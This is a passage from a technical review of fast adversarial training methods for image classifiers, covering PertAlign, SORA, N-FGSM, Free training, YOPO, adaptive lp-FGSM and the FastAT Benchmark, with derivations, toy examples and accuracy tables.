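FGSM training with a random start computes a gradient at the starting point x′ to choose the attack. Later it runs a backward pass at the perturbed picture to update the weights. Extending that backward pass by one layer, to the input, gives a second input gradient at almost no cost. PertAlign, the measure that Teymourian and colleagues propose, is the cosine between the two:

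PertAlign = cos(∇L(x′), ∇L(x′ + δ))

PertAlign uses the attack's own infinity-norm step to choose the point and a Euclidean angle to make the comparison. A training step takes two forward and two backward passes, the same as for FGSM. In the two-pixel example, if the random start is x itself, PertAlign is 0.32 for k = 15 and −0.18 for k = 40. GradAlign would give these values only if it happened to sample the corner.

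For a short step of size α in direction v, with g for the gradient at the start, the researchers derive

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2)·‖h⊥‖², with h = Hv/‖g‖₂

where h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g. PertAlign therefore has the same insensitivity as GradAlign to curvature that only makes the gradient longer or shorter. The formula gives 0.28 for the mild example, close to the true 0.32. For the strong one it gives about −4, which no cosine can be, because the step is much too long for the approximation.

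In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. GradAlign and ELLE's measure began to move at about the same time as PertAlign, so PertAlign's advantage in this run was that it needed less computation. The share of abnormal examples, where the attack lowers the loss, rose only after the accuracies had separated. The researchers suggest that PertAlign could be used to decide when to switch training to PGD, which an earlier method decided through repeated PGD tests.

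### From curvature to a step size

SORA, short for Second-Order Adaptive, uses the same pair of gradients to set the length of the attack step. Let p = sign(g). A quadratic approximation of the loss along p is

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + (α²/2)·pᵀHp

The second term uses the fact that gᵀp is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If the loss bends downwards along p, pᵀHp is negative and the maximum is where the derivative with respect to α is zero:

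α* = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp

Computing H directly would be far too expensive, but the second gradient, g′ ≈ g + αHp, already contains what the formula needs. Multiplying by p and rearranging gives pᵀHp = (pᵀg′ − ‖g‖₁)/α, and hence

α* = α / (1 − r), with r = pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁

The ratio r is the slope along p after the step divided by the slope before it. It is 1 when the loss is linear along p. If r is 1 or more, the loss is not bending downwards, and SORA takes the longest step it allows.

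In the two-pixel example, g = (2, 1) and ‖g‖₁ = 3. For k = 40, the full step of 0.1 leads to g′ = (2, −7), whose entries add up to −5, so r = −5/3 and

α* = 0.1 / (1 + 5/3) = 0.0375

This is the peak along the diagonal, with a loss of 1.056 compared with 0.9 for FGSM. For k = 15, the entries of g′ add up to zero, so r = 0 and the formula keeps the full step of 0.1. In the strong case, a single step size for both pixels cannot reach the true worst case, which has a loss of 1.206, because the two pixels move by very different amounts there.

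The training algorithm differs from the derivation in several ways. SORA calculates the step size for each batch from earlier batches, which avoids an extra pass. A moving average of r, with a weight of 0.05 on the newest batch, smooths out the noise. Every image in a batch shares the same limit, which SORA justifies by observing that collapse affects the whole data set. Pan found that some images fail at least 100 batches before the median, which suggests that a shared limit may react late for the most vulnerable ones.

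SORA also replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02. The SORA paper says this leaves the proof valid as long as the constant is small, but it changes the answer. In the strong example, the first calculation would give 0.0075. If the curvature stayed constant and SORA used the same step for every value, the moving average would eventually settle at the geometric mean of 0.02 and the ideal step, about 0.027. The loss there is 1.052, so the error has little effect in this case.

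Finally, each colour value receives its own random step between 0 and α*, which is meant to add the variety that Epsilon Overfitting calls for.

### Steps that leave the budget

SORA starts at a random point up to ε from the picture on each colour value, and α* may be as large as 2ε. It then clips only to the valid range of colours, not to the budget, so at a nominal budget of 8/255 a value can end up 24/255 from the original. If the random starts are independent of the gradient signs and α* is at its maximum, about half of all values end outside the budget. The typical Euclidean length of the perturbation is then around 2.2 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.74 for a corner of the box.

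SORA can train on perturbations larger than 8/255, so it does not search for the worst case within that budget. The tests still use 8/255, which makes its robust accuracies comparable with those of other methods, but some of the benefit may come from the larger training perturbations. Raising the maximum step from 1.5ε to 2ε and then 2.5ε increased PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.7% to 48.7% and then 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.8% and then 75.9%. N-FGSM also omits the step that clips perturbations to the budget, so comparing it with SORA is fairer on this point than comparing either with a method that stays within the budget.

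On CIFAR-10, SORA kept its step at the maximum throughout training, except in a few early batches. With the standard settings, the step shortens only when the average r drops below about 0.68. The curvature rule therefore contributed almost nothing to the CIFAR-10 results, where SORA and N-FGSM were practically equal under AutoAttack, at 43.8% and 44.0%.

### Results on harder data

PathMNIST forced the step size to adapt repeatedly. The figures below are averages of three runs with an 18-layer residual network at 8/255.

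| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% |
| ELLE | 79.8% | 34.6% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% |
| PGD-2 | 83.5% | 40.8% |
| PGD-10 | 77.6% | 50.7% |

Avoiding collapse on data where N-FGSM collapsed is an achievement, but the gap of more than 33 points exaggerates SORA's general advantage. ELLE was within a point of SORA, although it required about twice the training time and three times the memory. PGD-2 was five points more robust than SORA, but it needs three passes per training step instead of two.

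The researchers also used PathMNIST to choose two of SORA's settings, because the step never shrank on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They ran N-FGSM with its usual settings, which gave 18.8% accuracy under PGD-10. Halving its step raised this to 37.1%, much nearer to SORA's 43.6%. The same change lowered N-FGSM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nine points, which supports the claim that SORA performs better with one fixed set of settings. SORA is also sensitive to one of its settings. Raising the constant in the numerator from 0.02 to 0.05 cut its PathMNIST accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 19.9%.

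SORA also did not match the best one-step method everywhere, contrary to the paper's claim. ELLE beat it on PathMNIST with a different 18-layer network, by 39.9% to 34.8%, and N-FGSM beat it on Tiny-ImageNet with a wide network, by 16.6% to 14.3%. On a 100-class portion of ImageNet, SORA beat N-FGSM by 18.6% to 15.5% and its clean accuracy was eight points higher, but each result comes from a single run.

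To find out which parts of SORA matter, the researchers removed them one at a time on PathMNIST.

| Version | Clean | Under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SORA | 84.7% | 45.6% |
| Without random step sizes | 85.7% | 45.4% |
| With the step size clamped | 86.8% | 34.1% |
| Without the calculated step size | 89.9% | 17.2% |

Removing the random step sizes changes full SORA's result by 0.2 points, much less than the 1.7-point standard deviation between runs. This does not support Teymourian and colleagues' reading of the figures as evidence for varied perturbations. The calculated step size accounts for 28 points, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from shortening the step when the loss bends. The random starts that remain in every version may already supply enough variety.

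## How can a cheap search be made to choose better perturbations?

SORA adjusts the length of a one-step attack. Other methods change where the step starts, how much earlier computation the search reuses, or which norm determines the step's direction. Their compute requirements are easiest to judge against plain FGSM training, which takes two passes per weight update.

### A random start

FGSM-RS, the method that Wong and colleagues proposed, draws a random point η, with every entry between −ε and ε, and takes the sign step from there:

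δ = clip(η + α·sign(∇L(x + η)))

The method needs no extra pass because it computes the gradient at x + η instead of at x. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. All five runs used the same techniques for speeding up training.

| Training | Clean | Under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM-RS, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
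| FGSM from the last batch's perturbation | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12.2 |
| Free adversarial training | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues call FGSM-RS as effective as PGD training, but in their table it is 4.6 points less robust and takes less than a fifth of the time to train. The third row tests their idea that any non-zero starting point is enough. Training there starts each search from the previous batch's perturbation, which is arbitrary for the current images because it was computed for different ones, and this still prevented the collapse.

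*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* attributes the benefit to shorter perturbations, over which the loss is closer to linear. The perturbations are shorter because a value that starts near one limit and steps towards the other usually stops partway. If the start is independent of the gradient's signs, the typical Euclidean length is 82% of a full sign step's for α = ε, 89% for α = 1.25ε and 100% for α = 2ε, the setting at which FGSM-RS collapsed. A shorter step without noise can also work. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that FGSM training with a step of 4/255 did not collapse on CIFAR-10.

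The protection fails when the training budget is large enough. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports that FGSM-RS reached 46.1% robust accuracy, but that raising the training budget to 12/255 reduced this to 0.0%, with the test budget still at 8/255.

### More noise and no clipping

De Jorge and colleagues argue that the clip removes more of the attack step when the initial noise is larger. If the noise puts a value at 0.9ε and the attack then adds ε in the same direction, the clip reduces the total to ε, so the attack contributes only 0.1ε.

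Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the training picture and the FGSM step as an attack on that changed picture:

δ = η + α·sign(∇L(x + η)), with each entry of η between −2ε and 2ε

N-FGSM usually uses a step size of α = ε and does not clip δ back to the budget afterwards. A colour value can end up three times the budget from the original, as with SORA's longest steps, and about half of all values finish outside the budget. On CIFAR-10, δ typically has a Euclidean length of about 2.7, compared with 1.4 for FGSM-RS and 1.74 for a corner of the box. N-FGSM takes the same two passes as plain FGSM and about a third of the computation of GradAlign.

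The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Budget | Plain FGSM | GradAlign | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 66.0% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| 6/255 | 54.0% | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| 12/255 | 0.0% | 28.7% | 30.5% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 18.4% | 19.0% |

N-FGSM is no more robust than plain FGSM at 4/255 and 6/255, where plain FGSM does not collapse. Its advantage comes from keeping the one-step search useful at budgets where it would otherwise fail. Even two-step PGD training collapsed at larger budgets in these experiments, so the noise improved stability more than a second search step did.

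N-FGSM has somewhat lower clean accuracy than FGSM-RS. At 8/255, N-FGSM had 80.6% clean accuracy and 48.1% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 84.1% and 46.1% for FGSM-RS. GradAlign matched N-FGSM's robust accuracy with 81.9% clean accuracy. De Jorge and colleagues also trained networks on noise alone, which lowered clean accuracy much less than adversarial steps of similar size but gave no significant robustness against larger attacks.

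Longer perturbations do not explain the stability, because FGSM without noise collapsed at every larger step size tested. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy and a step of 1.5ε gave zero, so the noise apparently has to grow with the step. The default noise of 2ε also failed in some settings. On a wide network with ε = 16/255, useful robustness on CIFAR-10 required noise of 4ε, while photographs of house numbers required a shorter step instead.

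N-FGSM does not prevent robust overfitting either. On a longer training schedule, its robust accuracy peaked at 48.5% and then fell to 36.6% by the end, without a sudden collapse.

### What the noise may do to the loss surface

De Jorge and colleagues found that N-FGSM leaves a smooth loss surface, much like GradAlign's, and suggest that strong noise acts as an implicit penalty on irregularity. The two-pixel example shows one way this could happen. Plain FGSM always lands on the same corner, so bending the loss surface can lower the training loss substantially. With a random start, the step lands in many places, and bending the surface lowers the average loss over them by much less.

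The table gives the average loss each search finds, over all random starts, with a budget of 0.1.

| Search | k = 15 | k = 40 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 1.150 | 0.900 | 0.250 |
| FGSM-RS, α = ε | 1.123 | 1.026 | 0.097 |
| N-FGSM | 1.158 | 1.070 | 0.089 |
| True maximum | 1.217 | 1.206 | 0.010 |

Randomness removes more than 60% of the reward for curvature. The remaining reward is still about nine times the fall in the true maximum, which may be why noisy searches can also collapse. FGSM-RS and N-FGSM give nearly the same results in the toy example, although they differ more on real networks.

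Varying the step length has a similar effect. De Jorge and colleagues multiplied FGSM-RS perturbations by random factors between 0 and 1 and saw no collapse at any budget they tested. This baseline beat a published method that evaluates several points along the step and picks the best one. Because the scaling also shortens the perturbations, the result doesn't show how much the variety itself helps.

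### Two gradients from one backward pass

PertAlign gets an input gradient almost free from the backward pass that updates the weights. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses that gradient to build the next attack. It trains on each batch m times in a row, and every repeat runs as follows:

1. Compute the loss at x + δ and, in one backward pass, the gradients for the input and the weights.
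2. Add ε·sign(∇L) to δ, using the input gradient, and clip δ to the budget.
3. Update the weights with the weight gradient from the same pass.

The next repeat trains on the new δ. When a new batch arrives, the search starts from the previous batch's δ. Every weight update takes one pass, as in ordinary training, and dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes unchanged.

Saving computation this way has two drawbacks. Each perturbation is one update out of date because the search computed it for the previous weights. The network also sees the same pictures several times in a row, so it needs many repeats to develop a perturbation for each picture and to go through the training set often enough.

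In the comparison by Wong and colleagues, Free training with m = 8 was about as robust as their best FGSM-RS network, but it took 70% longer and its clean accuracy was five points lower. FGSM-RS uses two passes per update but needs fewer updates. De Jorge and colleagues gave Free training 96 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the other methods 30, so it used 1.6 times as much computation as FGSM. Free training also collapsed at larger budgets on all three of their datasets.

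### Search steps in the first layer

YOPO, short for "You Only Propagate Once", is another 2019 method. It starts from the observation that a perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

∇L(x + δ) = Jᵀs

where s is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, and J is the matrix of that layer's derivatives. Computing s requires a pass through the whole network, while multiplying by Jᵀ involves one layer. YOPO computes s, holds it fixed, and updates δ several times with

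δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(Jᵀs))

It then runs another full pass to refresh s. With five full passes and three updates after each, it updates δ 15 times using roughly the computation of five passes.

The extra updates help only if Jᵀs changes between them. If the first stage is a plain convolution, it is linear and J is constant, so all three updates point the same way and are equivalent to one clipped step three times as large. Including a non-linear unit in the first stage lets the direction change, though s still reflects the network's response at an earlier δ.

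Wong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this approach saves computation by removing redundant backpropagation. They judged that both it and Free training were faster than standard adversarial training but could still take hours or days.

### A start from earlier epochs

A random start knows nothing about the picture. ATTA and the prior-guided methods store the perturbation that the search found when the picture last appeared, and begin from it:

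δ_new = clip(δ_old + α·sign(∇L(x + δ_old)))

If the network changes slowly, successive one-step searches act a little like a multi-step attack spread over several epochs, though each search still takes one pass. Variants start from a running average of past perturbations or from a perturbation shared by many images.

The main drawback of storing perturbations is the memory they need. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each, so storing one perturbation per picture takes about 0.6 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. ImageNet, with about 1.28 million pictures of 150,000 values each, would need nearly 800 gigabytes. Training also shifts and mirrors pictures at random, so each stored perturbation must be shifted and mirrored in the same way to stay aligned with its picture.

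*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* finds that starting perturbations specific to each image give better robustness than random ones. But it uses a random start of +ε/2 or −ε/2 for each input value because, with a well-chosen step size, this gave comparable robustness without storing a perturbation for each image.

A control experiment by Mehouachi and Jabari suggests that the stored start may explain only part of the results of prior-guided training. FGSM-PGI, a leading method of this kind, reached 49.9% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 1.33 times the training time of plain FGSM. It uses a stored start and also penalises differences between the class scores at the starting point and at the attacked point. Mehouachi and Jabari combined the same type of penalty with an ordinary random start and an FGSM step. Two of their three runs averaged 49.3%, about half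 a point lower than FGSM-PGI. The third collapsed at epoch 37, and its best saved network reached 39.2%. The stored start may therefore contribute more to stability than to peak accuracy, although three runs are too few to establish that.

### Choosing the norm from the gradient

ZeroGrad (2021) sets the smallest gradient entries to zero, so the sign step doesn't change the corresponding input values. In tests by de Jorge and colleagues, it prevented the collapse but produced less robust models than N-FGSM at large budgets. Adaptive ℓp-FGSM, which Mehouachi and Jabari introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, replaces the sign step with an ℓp step, so input values with smaller gradients move less.

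Their premise is that collapse occurs when a gradient concentrated in few values meets the infinity norm. In their runs, the participation ratio, which measures the effective number of values in the gradient, dropped sharply at the collapse, and the angle θ between the gradient and its signs widened. The method tries to reduce this angle by a small fraction β. For each picture, it takes these steps:

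1. Compute the gradient g at the unperturbed picture and the angle θ.
2. Convert the entries to shares, ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁.
3. Compute the entropy gap ΔH = −(1/d)Σ log ρᵢ + Σ ρᵢ log ρᵢ.
4. Set q = 1 + [cos((1 − β)θ)/cos θ − 1]/ΔH, and p = q/(q − 1).
5. Take the ℓp step of size ε and train on the result.

The entropy gap enters because it gives the rate at which the cosine improves as q moves away from 1, the infinity-norm value:

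cos θₚ ≈ cos θ·(1 + (q − 1)ΔH)

Here θₚ is the angle between the gradient and the ℓp step. Solving for the desired cosine gives the formula in 4. Adding a small constant to each |gᵢ| avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

For the four-pixel gradient (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1), θ is 44 degrees and ΔH is 1.07. With β = 0.1, the rule gives p ≈ 16. At a budget of 0.1, the step becomes (0.098, −0.091, 0.086, 0.078), so the pixel with the smallest gradient moves 78% of the way to its limit. The step is 12% shorter than the sign step in Euclidean length.

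The formula does not always give concentrated gradients a lower p and spread-out ones a higher p, although Mehouachi and Jabari describe it that way. For example, the more even gradient (3, 2, 2, 1) gets p ≈ 13, lower than 16. As a gradient becomes nearly uniform, its angle and its entropy gap shrink together, and p approaches 1 + 1/(β − β²/2), which is about 11.5 for β = 0.1. Strong concentration can still lower p further. If the logarithms of a CIFAR-10 gradient's entries follow a bell curve and the participation ratio is 100, p is about 5.6. But two gradients with the same participation ratio can get different values of p, because ΔH also depends heavily on the entries closest to zero.

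### Results for adaptive ℓp-FGSM

The ImageNet results are for a 50-layer residual network under a 50-step PGD attack.

| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 38.2% | 25.9% | 0.08% |
| FGSM-RS | 36.9% | 25.1% | 16.5% |
| N-FGSM | 38.1% | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Adaptive ℓp-FGSM | 37.9% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

Clean accuracy at 6/255 was 48.6% for adaptive ℓp-FGSM and 47.7% for N-FGSM. The lead in robust accuracy is 2.7 points, but Mehouachi and Jabari copied the other three rows from de Jorge and colleagues' paper and did not rerun those methods, so differences in the optimiser or the code could account for some of the lead.

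On CIFAR-10, adaptive ℓp-FGSM's lead over N-FGSM shrinks under a stronger attack. With a wide network at 16/255, adaptive ℓp-FGSM had 37.2% accuracy under PGD and N-FGSM had 25.1%. Under AutoAttack the figures were 25.9% and 22.5%, so the lead fell from 12 points to about three. At 8/255, the lead under AutoAttack was less than a point, 42.4% to 41.7%. The PGD and AutoAttack figures probably come from different training runs, because FGSM-RS at 8/255 has 0.0% under PGD and 35.8% under AutoAttack, and one network could hardly produce both.

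The best-controlled test replaced only the attack step in the FastAT Benchmark's plain FGSM code. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 37.3% to 46.8%, and none of the three runs collapsed. Training took only 2% longer because the method adds no forward or backward passes. N-FGSM reached 47.8% accuracy in the same benchmark.

Adding a noisy start and the penalty on score differences raised the new method's robust accuracy to 49.6%, at 1.42 times the training time of plain FGSM. The control with an FGSM step averaged 49.3% over the two runs that did not fail. The ℓp step therefore added little peak robustness in this combination, but it raised clean accuracy by about three points, and none of its three runs failed.

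The method does not prevent every collapse. On CIFAR-100, ℓp-FGSM without noise collapsed late in training when Mehouachi and Jabari kept the β of 0.04 they had chosen on CIFAR-10. The reported 24.3% accuracy under AutoAttack comes from a network saved before the collapse. They recommend a larger β for CIFAR-100, so β does need some adjustment.

### Does the collapse belong to the infinity norm?

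Mehouachi and Jabari start from the claim that one-step training collapses under the infinity norm while Euclidean training resists collapse. They support this with two CIFAR-10 runs, in which training collapsed with an infinity-norm budget of 8/255 but stayed stable with a Euclidean budget of 32/255.

A Euclidean budget of 32/255 allows a much smaller perturbation than an infinity-norm budget of 8/255, even though the number is larger. The Euclidean budget limits the total length to 0.125, while an infinity-norm step of 8/255 has a length of 1.74, about 14 times as much. The comparison therefore changes both the norm and the size of the perturbation. The table converts several Euclidean budgets into the infinity-norm budget whose corners lie at the same distance from the picture.

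| Euclidean training on CIFAR-10 | Length | Equivalent infinity-norm budget |
|---|---|---|
| Stable run of Mehouachi and Jabari | 0.125 | 0.6/255 |
| Customary budget | 0.50 | 2.3/255 |
| Goodwin and colleagues | 1.0 | 4.6/255 |
| Length matched to 8/255 | 1.74 | 8/255 |

Plain FGSM training usually avoids catastrophic overfitting at infinity-norm budgets of 4/255 and even 6/255, so a Euclidean run with a budget equivalent to 0.6/255 should avoid it regardless of the norm.

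The third row comes from *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020), which extends FGSM-RS to the Euclidean norm. The search starts at a random point in the Euclidean ball, takes a step of 1.5ε along the normalised gradient, and rescales the perturbation if it falls outside the ball. Training a 50-layer network with this search took 2.9 hours, compared with 9.1 for seven-step PGD. The resulting network was more accurate than the PGD-trained one under weak attacks and less accurate under strong ones.

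This perturbation is eight times as long as the one in the 32/255 run, but it falls in the range where infinity-norm training tends not to collapse. Goodwin and colleagues also tested each network at its most robust epoch. For the one-step CIFAR-10 run, that epoch came about halfway through training, so a later collapse would not have affected the result.

De Jorge and colleagues compared the norms at matched lengths by setting the Euclidean and ℓ1 budgets to the length, in that norm, of a perturbation with every value at its infinity-norm limit. FGSM training collapsed under both norms, and N-FGSM prevented the collapse in both cases. They add that the collapse usually appeared at budgets well above those researchers normally test in these norms, which would explain why it seemed peculiar to the infinity norm.

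A Euclidean step and a sign step of the same length are not equally strong attacks. On a linear loss, the Euclidean step raises the loss 1/cos θ times as much, or about 1.25 times as much for a gradient whose entries follow a bell curve. The norm may therefore still affect how easily training collapses at a given length. But Euclidean training can also collapse, so the claim in its simple form is wrong.

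The length of the step is also an alternative explanation for the experiments with fixed p. Mehouachi and Jabari kept ε at 8/255 and found that CIFAR-10 training collapsed once p exceeded a threshold somewhere between 16 and 32. By their formula, an ℓp step is at most ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p) long. This limit is 1.05 at p = 16 and 1.35 at p = 32, which correspond to infinity-norm budgets of 4.8/255 and 6.2/255. Plain FGSM begins to fail at about the same lengths.

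The adaptive method has the same ambiguity, because lowering p for a picture also shortens its perturbation. Even at p = 72, the longest possible step on CIFAR-10 is 11% shorter than a sign step. Rescaling every ℓp step to the length of the sign step would show whether the change in direction prevents collapse. A second run could use sign steps shortened to the adaptive rule's lengths, which would show how much the shortening achieves alone.

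## How much robustness does a costlier search buy?

Most results for low-compute searches come from papers that each chose their own network, training schedule and test attack. These choices can change robust accuracy more than the search does. Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark in 2026 to hold those choices constant. They rewrote more than twenty methods in a single code base and trained each one three times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

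### One protocol for every method

Each run lasts 100 epochs with batches of 128 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, and uses no images from outside the dataset. All the methods use an 18-layer residual network (a slightly different version on Tiny-ImageNet), label smoothing and weight averaging. The final tests use the network saved at the epoch with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 or 2,000 held-out images.

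This selection hides collapses, because a network that loses its robustness at epoch 20 receives the score of its best earlier version. Plain FGSM training therefore scores 37.3% on CIFAR-10 instead of zero. The check also adds computation, since attacking 1,000 pictures with ten steps takes 10,000 single-picture passes, about a tenth of what an epoch of FGSM training uses.

The first table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, and the second gives training time. The tables include three methods not described earlier. FGSM-RS-CS combines a random start with measures for smoother convergence, LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the scores for clean and perturbed batches.

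| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% / 37.3% | 39.5% / 16.6% | 40.0% / 14.9% |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% / 47.8% | 53.2% / 24.9% | 47.5% / 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 79.4% / 48.0% | 54.6% / 25.4% | 45.4% / 17.9% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% / 48.6% | 54.8% / 26.2% | 43.6% / 18.7% |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% / 49.9% | 56.6% / 26.3% | 47.9% / 19.6% |
| LIET | 80.7% / 50.0% | 50.5% / 26.6% | 44.8% / 19.9% |
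| NuAT | 81.0% / 50.1% | 52.6% / 14.4% | 26.6% / 10.2% |
| PGD | 85.4% / 44.3% | 59.1% / 21.4% | 51.4% / 17.0% |
| PGD with averaging | 82.4% / 50.5% | 57.6% / 26.9% | 48.1% / 19.8% |

| Minutes of training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 33 | 35 | 135 |
| N-FGSM | 32 | 34 | 136 |
| GradAlign | 94 | 94 | 599 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 30 | 31 | 167 |
| FGSM-PGI | 44 | 44 | 187 |
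| LIET | 43 | 39 | 191 |
| NuAT | 49 | 52 | 255 |
| PGD | 116 | 112 | 476 |
| PGD with averaging | 117 | 117 | 476 |

PGD training has two rows because Pan and Yao also ran it without weight averaging. Averaging adds 6.2 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about a minute of training time. Their conclusion that one-step methods can surpass PGD training holds easily against the version without averaging. But the one-step methods all use averaging, so PGD training with averaging, in the last row, is the fairer comparison.

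In that comparison, N-FGSM's robust accuracy is 2.7 points lower on CIFAR-10, 2.0 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 point lower on Tiny-ImageNet, but it trains about three and a half times as fast. LIET's robust accuracy is 0.5 and 0.3 points lower on the first two datasets and equal on Tiny-ImageNet, and it trains in 33 to 40% of the time. Under the same protocol, Pan's later weight-reset method scores 50.5% on CIFAR-10, 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

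The longer search also preserves clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, PGD with averaging classifies 57.6% of clean images correctly and LIET only 50.5%, a much larger gap than in robust accuracy. FGSM-PGI comes close to PGD on both measures for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but on Tiny-ImageNet it uses 18.6 gigabytes of memory, about four times as much as PGD.

These rankings depend on testing with AutoAttack. Under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10, LIET leads PGD with averaging by 56.0% to 54.2%. ELLE is a more extreme case, with CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack averaging 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Those figures would fit two runs near 47% and one failed run near 3%. By the same reasoning, that failed run would have scored about 37% under PGD-50. If so, choosing the saved network by its PGD-10 accuracy selected one with masked gradients.

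### What a fixed protocol leaves out

The table gives times for one training run with settings already chosen. Teymourian and colleagues object that many fast methods need different settings for each dataset and network, which undermines the time saved. Three LIET runs on CIFAR-10 take 130 minutes, longer than one run of PGD with averaging, so even a small search for settings can cancel out the time saved.

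Pan's own method is sensitive to the weight it gives NuAT's penalty. The method uses a weight of 4.0 on CIFAR-10, but the same weight gave 11.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. There, a weight of 1.0 gave 26.6%, 1.25 gave 27.2%, and 2.0 gave 25.5%. The best weight on Tiny-ImageNet was 1.0. PGD training also has settings to choose, but it trained reliably on all three datasets.

A shared protocol can also favour some methods, because label smoothing and weight averaging suit some penalties better than others and the original papers tuned their methods for different schedules. Pan and Yao also helped invent LIET, one of the strongest entries. They released their code and logs, so others can check the comparison.

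The benchmark's single budget matters as well. Lin compared N-FGSM with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100 as the budget grew, testing both with AutoAttack.

| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 22.7% | 14.6% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD-10 | 23.8% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 4.1% |

PGD-10's nine extra search steps add about one percentage point of robust accuracy until the one-step method fails completely. At a budget of 32/255, though, PGD-10 also provides little robustness. It reaches 11.5% on CIFAR-10, where always predicting the same class would get 10%.

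### Adding search steps

Pan and Yao do not give the number of steps in their PGD search, so their results can't show what each step contributes. Gowal and colleagues varied the number of steps in 2020, using a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained with and without 500,000 extra images and tested with their full set of attacks.

| Search steps | Passes per training step | Total distance | Clean | Robust | Robust, with extra pictures |
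|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.25ε | 70.3% | 33.5% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.25ε | 87.8% | 47.8% | 53.9% |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25ε | 88.0% | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| 8 | 9 | 1.8ε | 86.3% | 50.1% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 11 | 2.2ε | 84.9% | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| 16 | 17 | 3.6ε | 85.9% | 51.3% | 58.9% |

The second step adds 14 points, the next eight add three, and the six after that add half a point. The one-step network has low clean accuracy, like the FGSM runs that Wong and colleagues stopped early. Gowal and colleagues also keep the most robust saved network, so the first row probably describes a network from shortly before a collapse.

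The large jump in robustness therefore comes when the search begins to work, and the number of steps this takes varies between experiments. In the runs by Qin and colleagues, training failed with two steps but worked with four, and de Jorge and colleagues saw two-step training collapse at larger budgets. Methods such as N-FGSM achieve the same jump with one step, which explains why they look so good beside plain FGSM and only adequate beside PGD.

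The later gains in the table may come partly from the greater distance each colour value can travel, rather than from the number of steps alone. Gowal and colleagues reduced the step size as they added steps, but only down to 0.007. Between one and four steps, the total distance stays at 1.25ε, which is too short to cross the whole budget from a random start. Beyond four steps, it grows with the number of steps. Going from two steps to four at a fixed distance added only 0.2 points without extra pictures and 1.6 with them. Four larger steps might therefore recover part of the gain attributed to eight.

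Newer results suggest that the value of extra steps depends on the data. When Teymourian and colleagues trained on the tissue images in PathMNIST, robust accuracy was ten points higher with ten steps than with two, more than three times the gap in the table.

### Does training need the worst case?

If a stronger search always produced better training pictures, it should help from the first epoch. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that it does not. The paper introduces a test of how far a search has converged, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). With g as the gradient of the loss at x + δ, the test computes

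c(δ) = max over ‖δ′‖∞ ≤ ε of (δ′ − δ)·g = ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g

This is the largest further rise in loss available within the budget, as estimated from the local gradient. It is zero when every colour value either has zero gradient or is already at the limit in the direction of its gradient. A large c means the search stopped too soon or in the wrong place.

In the two-pixel example with mild curvature, c is 0.3 at the unperturbed picture. At the FGSM corner the gradient is (2, −2), so c is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. Three steps of PGD bring it down to 0.028, and at the true maximum it is zero. The FGSM corner has a higher loss than the starting point but a worse c, because the loss now rises steeply as the second pixel moves back toward its original value.

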